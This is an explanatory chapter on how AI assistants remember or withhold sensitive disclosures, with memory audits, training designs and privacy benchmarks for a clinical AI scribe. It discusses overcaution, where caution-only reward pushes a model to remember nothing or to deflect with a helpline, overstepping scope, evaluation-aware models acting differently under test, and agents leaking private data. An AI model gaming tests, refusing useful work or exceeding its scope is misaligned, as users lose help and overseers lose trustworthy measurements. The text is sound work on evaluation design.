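Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their data under GDPR and donated it. The researchers searched the files for the entries that ChatGPT logs when it updates its memory, and traced each one to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 people. Taheri and colleagues cite this audit for the finding that ChatGPT created 96% of memories unasked.

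The researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label the contents. It labeled 28% of the memories as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing data in the GDPR's special categories, such as health and religion. It also labeled 52% as containing psychological information. This was usually less intrusive than it sounds, because the label covers any preference, wish or goal, and nearly three-quarters of the psychological memories contained one. But the label also covers a note that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

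These labels are rough. When two of the researchers checked 100 memories for personal data by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74%.

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella had GPT-5 label 12,112 memories from 766 users, a larger and more international sample. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had requested them. The most sensitive group, which includes mental health crises, addiction, immigration status and domestic violence, had 84 memories (0.7%) from 46 users (6%). One of these memories listed six drugs, most with exact doses, and another contained a student's database username and password.

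Garimella also found 703 memories that identified somebody other than the user, such as a child, a colleague or a former partner. These people have no way to know about the memory or ask OpenAI to delete it, and the undocumented cousin in a patient's notes is in the same position.

Garimella calls the analysis a first pass that took a few hours, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general picture. One audit found 7% of memories sensitive and the other 0.7%, but the results are compatible because Dash and colleagues counted any detail about someone's health, while Garimella's category is much narrower.

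Neither audit can show how much ChatGPT declined to store. If ChatGPT stored 80 disclosures of domestic violence, OpenAI's training failed if users had mentioned it 100 times, but nearly always worked if they had mentioned it 10,000 times. Dash and colleagues came closest to finding out. In the conversations they studied, GPT-4o identified 12,784 messages that contained personal data but had not led to a memory. The files don't record whether ChatGPT left this information out because it was sensitive, already in the memory or seemingly unlikely to be useful again.

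### What people want an assistant to remember

Storing a sensitive fact can help the user. Taheri and colleagues interviewed a blind person who was tired of a smart speaker that kept forgetting they were blind, and who was about to pay for ChatGPT. "I don't want to keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see," they said. The policy OpenAI described in 2024 would fail this person unless they knew to ask ChatGPT to remember their blindness.

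The subject of a disclosure poorly predicted whether participants wanted an assistant to remember it. One didn't mind an assistant knowing about skin problems but might not want it to remember questions about "feminine health". Another wanted no medical information saved, while a third was pleased that an assistant remembered their weight when they discussed medication doses.

Participants often told an assistant what they needed without saying why. A wheelchair user asked for accessible outings but never named their condition. This suggests that an assistant could compromise between storing a disclosure and forgetting it by storing "suggest places without steps" and leaving out the diagnosis. Taheri and colleagues recommend building assistants around such statements of need. This protects users only partly, since a note about screen readers still suggests that the user is blind.

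Eight participants discussed having a button on each message to choose whether the assistant should remember it, and four declined it. One of them said they couldn't define in advance when a fact would matter. Their assistant had learned that caregivers helped them in the morning, and now whenever it suggested drinking water, it also advised having a caregiver loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. Another participant thought the assistant might just need "better training overall".

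Two participants instead judged a remembered fact by whether it was relevant when it came up again. One also wanted the assistant to explain where the fact came from and why it was mentioning it. A developer could train for both, but would need examples of later conversations as well as the original disclosure.

The study had 12 participants, so it can't show how common these wishes are, and survivors of abuse may want different things. But one participant was happy for ChatGPT to remember everything as long as nobody else could get into the account, a condition that isn't met for a woman whose partner uses the same tablet.

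### Four training routes

A company could teach an assistant these distinctions in at least four ways, and could combine them.

| Route | What goes in | What the training rewards | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles | A document describing the behaviour, with practice cases | Answers and actions that fit the document | The principles are too general to settle the case |
| Rated examples | Conversations, with model answers and ratings from clinicians or survivors | Responses like those the raters preferred | Raters disagree, or never see what the assistant stored |
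| Separate classifier | Conversations that people have labelled sensitive or ordinary | Correct labels | It reacts to the subject without knowing who can read the record |
| Reinforcement learning on information flows | Scenarios with a task, some facts and a recipient | Passing on what the recipient needs and nothing else | The scenario writers' norms differ from the user's |

### Written principles

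OpenAI (2025) publishes its principles in the Model Spec. Under the October 2025 version, a model that is unsure whether something is private should "err on the side of treating the content as confidential by default". A refusal to reveal something confidential should not give away what it is protecting. A scribe that leaves a telling gap makes this mistake. When a user is in distress, the model "should never change or quit the conversation". The main changes listed for August 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concern other subjects, such as how a model should relate to teenagers.

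The Model Spec requires a model to keep to the scope it has agreed with the user, even when going further seems better for that person. Within that scope, the model should prefer actions that are easy to reverse.

Two of the document's examples show when OpenAI wants the model to hold back. In one, a user on a video call leaves a pan on a lit stove and walks out of view. The model should say nothing at first, because a warning would be premature, but it should speak up when black smoke rises from the pan. In the other, a user is frightened by someone hanging around outside their home at night. The model should advise them to call the emergency services, but OpenAI labels an answer "Overstepping" if the model contacts the police itself.

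Under these rules, the scribe in the clinic example would exceed its scope if it paused on its own initiative, even if the pause would be considerate. But OpenAI says that a product's design can set the scope, so the scribe could pause or hold a note if the vendor had built in that function and the doctor knew about it.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It lists privacy among the values Claude should weigh, and tells Claude to point people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It also advises that the best time to check with a person is usually just before a destructive action. By that advice, a scribe should ask before deleting the only copy of a disclosure.

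The constitution also explains why Anthropic is wary of narrow rules. If Claude were trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't help the person, it might learn more broadly that covering itself matters more than helping. An assistant trained to go quiet at every mention of abuse could learn the same lesson.

Principles are also a target that models can miss. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The memories found by Dash and colleagues and by Garimella show how far behaviour can fall short of a stated policy, even one as simple as not storing health details unless the user asks.

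### Examples rated by clinicians

Experts can also show a model what to do. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and asked outside experts to review them. Clinicians wrote ideal answers and rated the models' answers. OpenAI then trained GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time, to follow the guides more closely.

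Clinicians compared more than 1,800 responses in deliberately difficult conversations. The updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o on severe mental health symptoms, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance on AI. These are large improvements, though over a model from the previous year.

The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had each flipped a coin. So a model trained on one clinician's ratings will quite often learn to give answers that another would mark down. In OpenAI's automated tests, the updated model scored 91% compliant on suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. But the tests measured compliance with OpenAI's own guide, parts of which some clinicians would probably dispute.

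A more serious limitation for training an assistant to hold back is that the clinicians rated what ChatGPT said and not what it stored. A kind and accurate reply to an abused woman can still endanger her if her partner later finds it on their shared tablet. A survivor or a domestic violence advocate might notice this sooner than a psychiatrist, but OpenAI's report mentions neither among its raters. To judge whether ChatGPT had held back properly, raters would need to see what it saved to memory, know who else could open the account, and read a later conversation in which the subject might come up.

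### A classifier or the model's own judgement

A classifier is a model trained only to sort conversations into categories. A company can set the scribe to hold the note automatically whenever a classifier labels a consultation sensitive. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement for other purposes. For example, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes OpenAI's plan to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic has used a classifier to determine when Claude's app shows a banner with crisis helplines.

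In late 2025, OpenAI began introducing a tool that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. If the tool is not confident, ChatGPT applies the safeguards for teenagers, which an adult can remove by proving their age. This would be a good pattern for held notes because it is cautious when unsure and easy for a person to correct.

A classifier is practical because the vendor can change its threshold without retraining the assistant and can log every decision for later checks. The classifier can also be small, like the trained model that did well on Wang and colleagues' Chinese suicide chats. But a classifier that labels conversations by subject would give the same label to the woman who wants the violence on record and the woman who doesn't.

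A general model can take more into account. If the patient mentions that her partner reads her phone, the model can infer that the partner might see the note that will appear there. But its decisions are harder to predict, and it may announce what it has left out, as many models did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A sensible system would use a classifier to find possible sensitive moments, a general model to suggest how to handle them, and ordinary software to limit both to actions that somebody can undo.

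OpenAI's newer work also uses a separate model for part of the work, but with the opposite purpose. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or somebody else. A model trained for the task writes them, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations if there is a serious safety concern.

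In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within single long conversations, training ChatGPT to use earlier context improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters here because the summaries are used to note whether somebody is suicidal.

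The sensitivity of a disclosure was a reason not to store it under the 2024 policy, but is the reason to store it in a safety summary. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and does not use them for personalisation, and a risk to life is a good reason to make an exception. But ChatGPT can still use safety context in high-risk situations when memory is off or in a temporary chat, which somebody who chose either option to keep a suicidal thought private may not expect.

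### Training on where information should go

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many responses, a grader scores each one, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader could score whether information reached only the people who should have it, which would make contextual integrity a training signal.

*Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes training models to share only the information a task needs. The researchers generated about 700 artificial scenarios in which an assistant had a task and a mix of information it should and shouldn't share. An assistant booking a physiotherapy session, for instance, should mention the user's bad knee but not their depression. Training rewarded responses for including what the task needed and penalised them for including the rest. The trained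 models leaked less and did their tasks about as well as before. They also improved on tests that the researchers had not written.

That is encouraging, particularly with so few examples. But somebody has to decide which information belongs on which side, and that is much easier in a scenario about booking an appointment than in one about a violent partner. Taheri and colleagues cite Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, who argue that much of this research treats contextual integrity as a checklist and neglects the norms of real communities.

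Developers could ask users instead. In another study that Taheri and colleagues cite, 300 ChatGPT users judged whether various flows of information were appropriate, and safeguards such as anonymisation affected their judgements more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. A model trained on those answers would learn what most people think in ordinary situations. But for an abused woman, the recipient matters most, and anonymising a note doesn't help if her partner finds it on her phone.

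Dash and colleagues tried to protect users by training models to reword their messages before ChatGPT receives them. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the reworded messages no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. This works well for general advice, but if "my partner hits me" became "how do people leave violent partners?", ChatGPT could not help the user with their own situation.

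### Why rewarding caution alone produces silence

In this invented example, a user mentions 1,000 facts over a year, 20 of which would do harm if stored. The developer deducts 20 points for each harmful fact the assistant stores and awards none for useful ones. The table below shows how three assistants would score, and its last column gives their scores if the developer also awarded one point for each useful fact stored.

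| What the assistant does | Harmful facts stored | Useful facts stored | Score for caution alone | Score with a point per useful fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores everything | 20 | 980 | −400 | 580 |
| Stores nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filters out 90% of the harmful facts and 5% of the useful ones | 2 | 931 | −40 | 891 |

If the assistant is scored only on caution, storing nothing earns the top score, and even an assistant that perfectly filters what it stores could only match it. Training would then push the model towards forgetting everything, including the fact that its user is blind. If remembering useful facts also earns points, the assistant that filters scores much higher than the one that stores nothing.

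A developer could make this mistake unintentionally, because checking an assistant's stored memories reveals harmful ones but not missing ones. The two audits counted only what ChatGPT had stored, so a version that remembered nothing would have passed both. Raters who see only the stored notes will also overlook what is missing, so they need to see the later conversation too, in which the blind user has to explain everything again.

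Caution in conversation has the same problem. If raters penalise bad advice about abuse but not unhelpful answers, a model can score well by giving a helpline number and changing the subject. OpenAI did look for side effects of its safety summaries and found no meaningful difference in which responses users preferred in everyday chats.

### A training pair

Developers can discourage both errors with pairs of conversations that are nearly identical but call for different responses. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her boyfriend hit her again on Sunday, and asks for help writing down what happened before she forgets the details. In one version she adds that she is on a tablet they share, and in the other that she is on her own phone and he doesn't know the passcode.

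In both versions, the chatbot should help her write the account in her own words, with the date and her injuries. On the shared tablet, it should store nothing in its memory, warn her while she is still there that the conversation will stay in the history until she deletes it, and help her think of a safer place for the account. On her own phone, it should offer to remember the account so that she can add to it later, and store it if she agrees.

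The developer should reward the model only if it gets both versions right. A model that always stores disclosures gets only the phone version right, and one that never stores them gets only the tablet version right. Each would score 50% if the developer marked the conversations separately, but zero if it marked them in pairs. A model that chose at random would get a quarter of the pairs right. One that responded to violence with only a helpline number would fail every time.

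A model could still pass by learning that the word "both" means it shouldn't store anything. The developer would need many variations to prevent this. In one, she shares the tablet with the sister who has taken her in. In another, she has her own phone, but her boyfriend made her tell him the passcode.

The developer should also include a version in which she says nothing about the device, because most people wouldn't think to mention it. The model then can't tell whether anyone else can see the conversation. It should store nothing for the moment, since she can always repeat herself, and it should ask her. Survivors and advocates should help write the question, because her boyfriend may scroll back and read it.

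## How the behaviour could be tested

An AI tool can improve on one measure of holding back by getting worse on another. A scribe that paused whenever a patient mentioned her home would miss very few disclosures, but it would also lose much of the consultation. A test therefore needs at least six measures:

- misses, as a share of all sensitive moments;
- false alarms, as a share of all ordinary moments;
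- delay, the time between the disclosure and the tool's response;
- leaks, the disclosures that the wrong person can still read or hear after the tool has acted;
- losses, the useful material that disappears, such as the dose of a new drug;
- inference, how often an observer who sees only the result can tell that someone made a disclosure.

Delay is hard to measure because many disclosures have no clear starting point. *DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, warns that clinicians' safety labels for individual turns were unreliable. *MemoProAgent* (2026), which concerns assistants that watch continuously and choose when to speak, suggests a better method. Its test marks a window in which speaking up would be right, and 32 annotators checked the windows. For the patient whose partner keeps her car keys, the window might open when she mentions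 the keys.

Rajasekhar and colleagues propose measuring leaks by searching the whole output for each sensitive term, since a term can remain in an unexpected place. For example, an assistant might leave violence out of the history in a medical note but mention it in the plan, as a referral.

Their results also show why the observer in a test should know how the tool works. One method they tested blurs speech to stop software from transcribing it. At the mildest setting, standard speech recognisers got nearly every word wrong. A recogniser trained on speech blurred the same way had an error rate of 60%, which fell to 41% after further training on similar recordings. An abusive partner has a similar advantage over a stranger because he knows the patient and what he has done to her.

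### Matched pairs

A laboratory test could use matched pairs of recordings, like the training conversations described earlier. In one recording, a patient with headaches tells the doctor that her partner hit her on Sunday. In the other, a nurse describes an invented case to a trainee, or a patient says she stayed up late reading a novel in which a man hits his wife, or mentions a news story about a footballer who hit his girlfriend. A tool that reacts only to the words will raise a false alarm in every recording of the second kind.

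Some counterparts are more sensitive than they seem. A nurse who describes a real patient reveals something about that patient, and a woman who asks on behalf of "a friend" may be asking about herself. The testers should decide on the right response to each recording before the test, with help from survivors and clinicians, and report how often they disagreed.

The recordings should then vary in the speaker's accent, her language, how directly she speaks, and who else is present. Who else is present can change the right response as well as the difficulty. If the partner is in the room and the patient only hints, an alert on the doctor's screen could endanger her, so the tester should count the alert as a failure even though the tool recognised the hint.

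Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests at least 100 distinct items for a complex test with several turns. A hundred pairs in four accents and three degrees of directness would make 2,400 recordings. Ten pairs in many more accents could reach the same total but would show much less about how the tool handles new conversations.

It would also help to include a few disclosures that no working tool should miss. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models with biology questions, similarly includes 15 requests that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. If a scribe misses "my partner hits me" in a quiet room, it probably has a fault that makes the rest of its results meaningless.

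### Why the fewest misses may not be best

The table shows invented results for three scribes on 100 matched pairs. Each visit contains ten facts that the next doctor needs, and each pause makes the scribe miss two of them.

| | Scribe A | Scribe B | Scribe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Pauses | Pauses | Holds the note for review |
| Misses, out of 100 disclosures | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| False alarms, out of 100 ordinary visits | 70 | 10 | 12 |
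| Typical delay | 3 seconds | 10 seconds | Acts after the visit |
| Disclosures that reach the online account | 31 | 38 | 6 |
| Useful facts lost | 17% | 10% | None |
| How often an observer picks the visit with the disclosure, if the account doesn't contain it | 65% | 95% | 52% |

Scribe A misses the fewest disclosures, but it often pauses too late to keep them out, so 31 still reach the patient's account. Scribe C misses three times as many, but only six reach the account. Scribe B recognises ordinary visits far better than Scribe A, so a gap in its notes is stronger evidence of a disclosure, as shown earlier with Bayes' rule. Scribe C's results hold only if doctors handle held notes correctly, so a test would have to check that too.

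Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs*, found that one model protected bystanders' privacy but became much worse at answering questions about the main speaker. They played models recordings of a main speaker with somebody else talking in the background, and told the models to ignore the background voice. A model passed a question about the bystander by choosing "I don't know". Llama-Omni 2 did so 87% of the time, more than any other model without special training. But it got only 33% of questions about the main speaker right, compared with 96% without the instruction.

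The researchers combine four accuracies, one for each speaker with and without the instruction, into a harmonic mean:

score = 4 / (1/*a*₁ + 1/*a*₂ + 1/*a*₃ + 1/*a*₄)

This formula penalises any single weak result heavily. Llama-Omni 2 scores 34%, although its ordinary average is 58%. A clinic would still need the separate figures, because a leak and a lost blood pressure reading cause very different amounts of harm.

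Training raised another model's score on protecting the bystander from 32% to 96% without making it worse on the main speaker. But in the test, the model is told whose speech to ignore, whereas a scribe has to listen to the patient and work out which of her words need protection.

### Privacy tests

Several tests apply contextual integrity to language models. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConfAIde, a test whose hardest part resembles an AI notetaker's job. In 20 invented meetings, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem, and make clear that the colleague must not find out. They also mention something everybody needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins, and the model writes a summary for everyone.

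GPT-4 revealed the secret in 39% of its summaries and left out the shared information in 10%. InstructGPT, an older model, revealed the secret in only 9% but left out the shared information in 64%. GPT-4 made at least one of these errors in 42% of its summaries, compared with 68% for InstructGPT. These models are long out of date, but counting both errors is still a good way to score a notetaker. The test doesn't show whether a model would hold back without being asked, because the speakers say who must not know the secret and the instructions tell the model to protect privacy.

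PrivacyLens (Shao and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers about privacy with their behaviour. The researchers asked models whether sharing particular information would be acceptable, then had them write an email or post that might reveal it. Models often revealed information they had just answered should not be shared. A vendor therefore can't test how a scribe will behave by asking it whether domestic violence is sensitive.

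Newer tests involve more people and more software. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) gave models notes about an employee's health, family or immigration status and had them reply on that person's behalf in a work group chat. GPT-5.5 leaked private information in 49% of the chats. The strictest privacy instructions cut this to 9%, but also cut the share of useful answers from 82% to 66%. Five smaller models, of the kind a clinic might run on its own computers to keep recordings private, leaked in 58% to 69% of chats.

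*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software such as email and calendars. The agents leaked protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of 936 tasks. These rates overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. The differences between types of information are more informative. On average, the agents leaked credit card details 17% of the time but booking details 77% of the time, and a leaked hotel booking could show a violent husband where his wife has gone.

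Testers should run each recording several times, on the finished product, because the results also changed with repetition and with the surrounding software. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks on the first attempt, and in 46.0% at least once in five attempts. With different surrounding software, it leaked in 43.6% of tasks on the first attempt.

Both tests start with the secret already in a file or a set of notes, and measure whether the model passes it on. A scribe must first decide what to put in the notes.

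*VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a listening tool. It simulates a smart speaker that several people share at home. One person mentions something private, such as a worry about medical results, and later either the same person or someone else asks about it. The device should recognise who is asking by their voice and answer only the person who mentioned it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice 76% of the time in English when the first person had asked it to keep the matter between them, and 66% of the time when nobody had asked. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. A text-only Gemini model with perfect labels for who was speaking reached 85%, so a large part of the difficulty lay in the audio. The models ranked in a similar order when tested on recordings by 18 volunteers instead of the synthetic voices used in the main test.

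This tests whether the device holds back without being asked, but each conversation is only a few sentences long and contains a clear secret. The device also only has to protect the secret from someone with a different voice. In the clinic example, the partner makes the patient log in herself, so recognising her would not protect her.

### Tests of needless refusal

Tests of needless refusal are the nearest thing to an established measure of false alarms. XSTest, one of the best known, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 dangerous prompts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses it to count both kinds of error. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, such as questions about prevention research, and responded appropriately to 98.6% of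 the clearly dangerous ones.

These tests score a model's replies to requests. A scribe receives no request and gives no reply, so it could delete every mention of violence from its notes without refusing anything. The equivalent test for a scribe would count the harmless passages it removed from the record.

### Tests with people in distress

In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran a test similar to the matched pairs described above. They wrote an everyday conversation with 21 user messages, about things like cooking and replying to a friend, and added five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version all five hints come in the last message, and in another they come one every five messages. Community mental health support workers helped write the hints, and two of them set the response they would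 expect in each case.

GPT-5.5 met that standard in 59% of conversations when the hints came together, but in only 3% when they were spread out. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 97% and 87%. The support workers' expectations hardly changed between the two versions. The hints in conversations an AI scribe records are mostly spread out, so a test that uses only plain, self-contained disclosures could make the scribe look much better than it is.

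The comparison between companies is less reliable than the comparison between versions, because a Claude model graded all the replies and Anthropic's guidance warns against letting a model grade related models. But when one of the researchers scored 80 replies without seeing which version they came from, the scores closely matched the model's. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning and tested them without the safeguards that companies add to their products.

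An assistant scores highest on the test when it puts its task aside and talks about the danger. That is the wrong standard for a tool that listens to other people, because a scribe should not raise the danger aloud in front of a violent partner. Neither the test nor the clinicians' ratings of ChatGPT cover what an assistant stores.

### Actors, simulations and real patients

Medical schools have long hired actors to play patients, and the same method would work for testing a scribe. One actor can make a disclosure at a known moment in a real consulting room, while a second actor plays the partner sitting beside her. Clinics could agree to the visits in advance without knowing when they will happen. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) had people play fictional clients and put each warning sign into their own words, which gives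 more variety than a script.

Language models can play patients much more cheaply than actors can. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a model played users in 20-turn conversations, after pilot tests in which most conversations had converged by about turn 15. Real patients, however, may take several visits to bring up their main concern. Simulated patients may also be too articulate, and neither models nor actors have the fear that a real patient may have of what will happen at home.

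Real disclosures would avoid this, but collecting them is hard to justify. To count a scribe's misses, researchers need a complete record of what the patient said, and that record puts her at risk. It may also include details about her children and partner, who haven't agreed to its use. Anthropic has tested Claude on real conversations about suicide that users shared through a feedback button. Those users shared them deliberately, but someone who presses the button in a crisis may not be thinking about research, and people who share may differ from people who don't.

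A clinic could run the detector silently beside its ordinary scribe and store only whether the detector would have acted. After each visit, the doctor would record whether anything sensitive had come up. This needs no extra audio, but it counts only the disclosures that the doctor noticed. Patients should consent before the visit and again afterwards, when they know what they said. Researchers who listen to recordings also need a plan for responding if they hear that a child is in danger, and should explain it to patients beforehand.

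### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of tests and real conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Newer models are probably better at telling them apart.

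A test of an AI scribe would be easy to recognise if every patient had headaches and mentioned her partner ten minutes in. If the model's training rewarded caution in conversations that looked like tests, it might be less cautious in ordinary ones, even without any intent to deceive.

Testers can make it harder for a scribe to recognise a test by inserting invented disclosures into real conversations, with the patients' permission. Peart and colleagues describe earlier work that did this with psychotherapy transcripts. Testers can also run the same recording twice, once with a remark suggesting that it is an exercise, and see whether the scribe's behaviour changes. Vendors may train on published recordings, so it helps to keep some private, as *DistressBench* does with half of its conversations.

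The best check on a test is to compare its results with ordinary use. If a scribe holds 6% of notes in realistic tests but only 1% in a clinic where doctors report just as many disclosures, the test results are misleading.

### A trial in clinics

Laboratory tests can't show whether a pause makes patients more willing to talk. Nobody appears to have published the kind of trial that could, in which chance assigns each clinic to one of three arrangements:

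1. The scribe records throughout, unless someone stops it.
2. The scribe pauses by itself when it recognises a sensitive moment.
3. The scribe privately prompts the clinician, who decides whether to pause.

Randomising whole clinics makes sense, because a doctor who gets used to pausing for one patient will probably do so for others. Patients in every group should learn before the visit what the scribe does, since a pause they don't know about can't encourage them to speak.

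To count disclosures, the trial could ask clinicians to tick a box after every visit and patients to answer a short anonymous questionnaire before leaving, away from anyone who came with them. It can't use the scribe's notes for this, because an automatic pause would keep some of the disclosures it had encouraged out of the notes.

Suppose that patients disclose something sensitive in 5% of visits and the researchers want to detect a rise to 7%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of visits needed in each of two groups is:

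*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200

This calculation treats every visit as independent, but visits to the same clinic resemble each other, so researchers multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of visits per clinic and ρ measures how alike visits to the same clinic are. With 100 visits per clinic and ρ at 0.01, each group needs about 4,400 visits, twice as many as before. Three groups would need 132 clinics, and more if the researchers wanted to compare every pair of groups without raising the risk of a false finding.

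A trial that measured only disclosures of domestic violence would need to be far larger. If patients disclosed it in one visit in a thousand, detecting the same proportional rise, from 0.10% to 0.14%, would take about 118,000 visits per group before the allowance for clinics. Researchers could reduce that number by working in clinics that ask every patient about violence, where disclosures are more common, although the result might not apply elsewhere.

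The trial should also track how many patients accept help, whether the next doctor has the information they need, and whether anyone else reads the record, because more disclosures would not prove that patients were safer. Researchers should agree with each patient, in the clinic, on a safe way to contact them about this. Serious harm from a leaked note is probably too rare for a trial of this size to measure, so an independent committee should review every reported case and be able to stop the trial.
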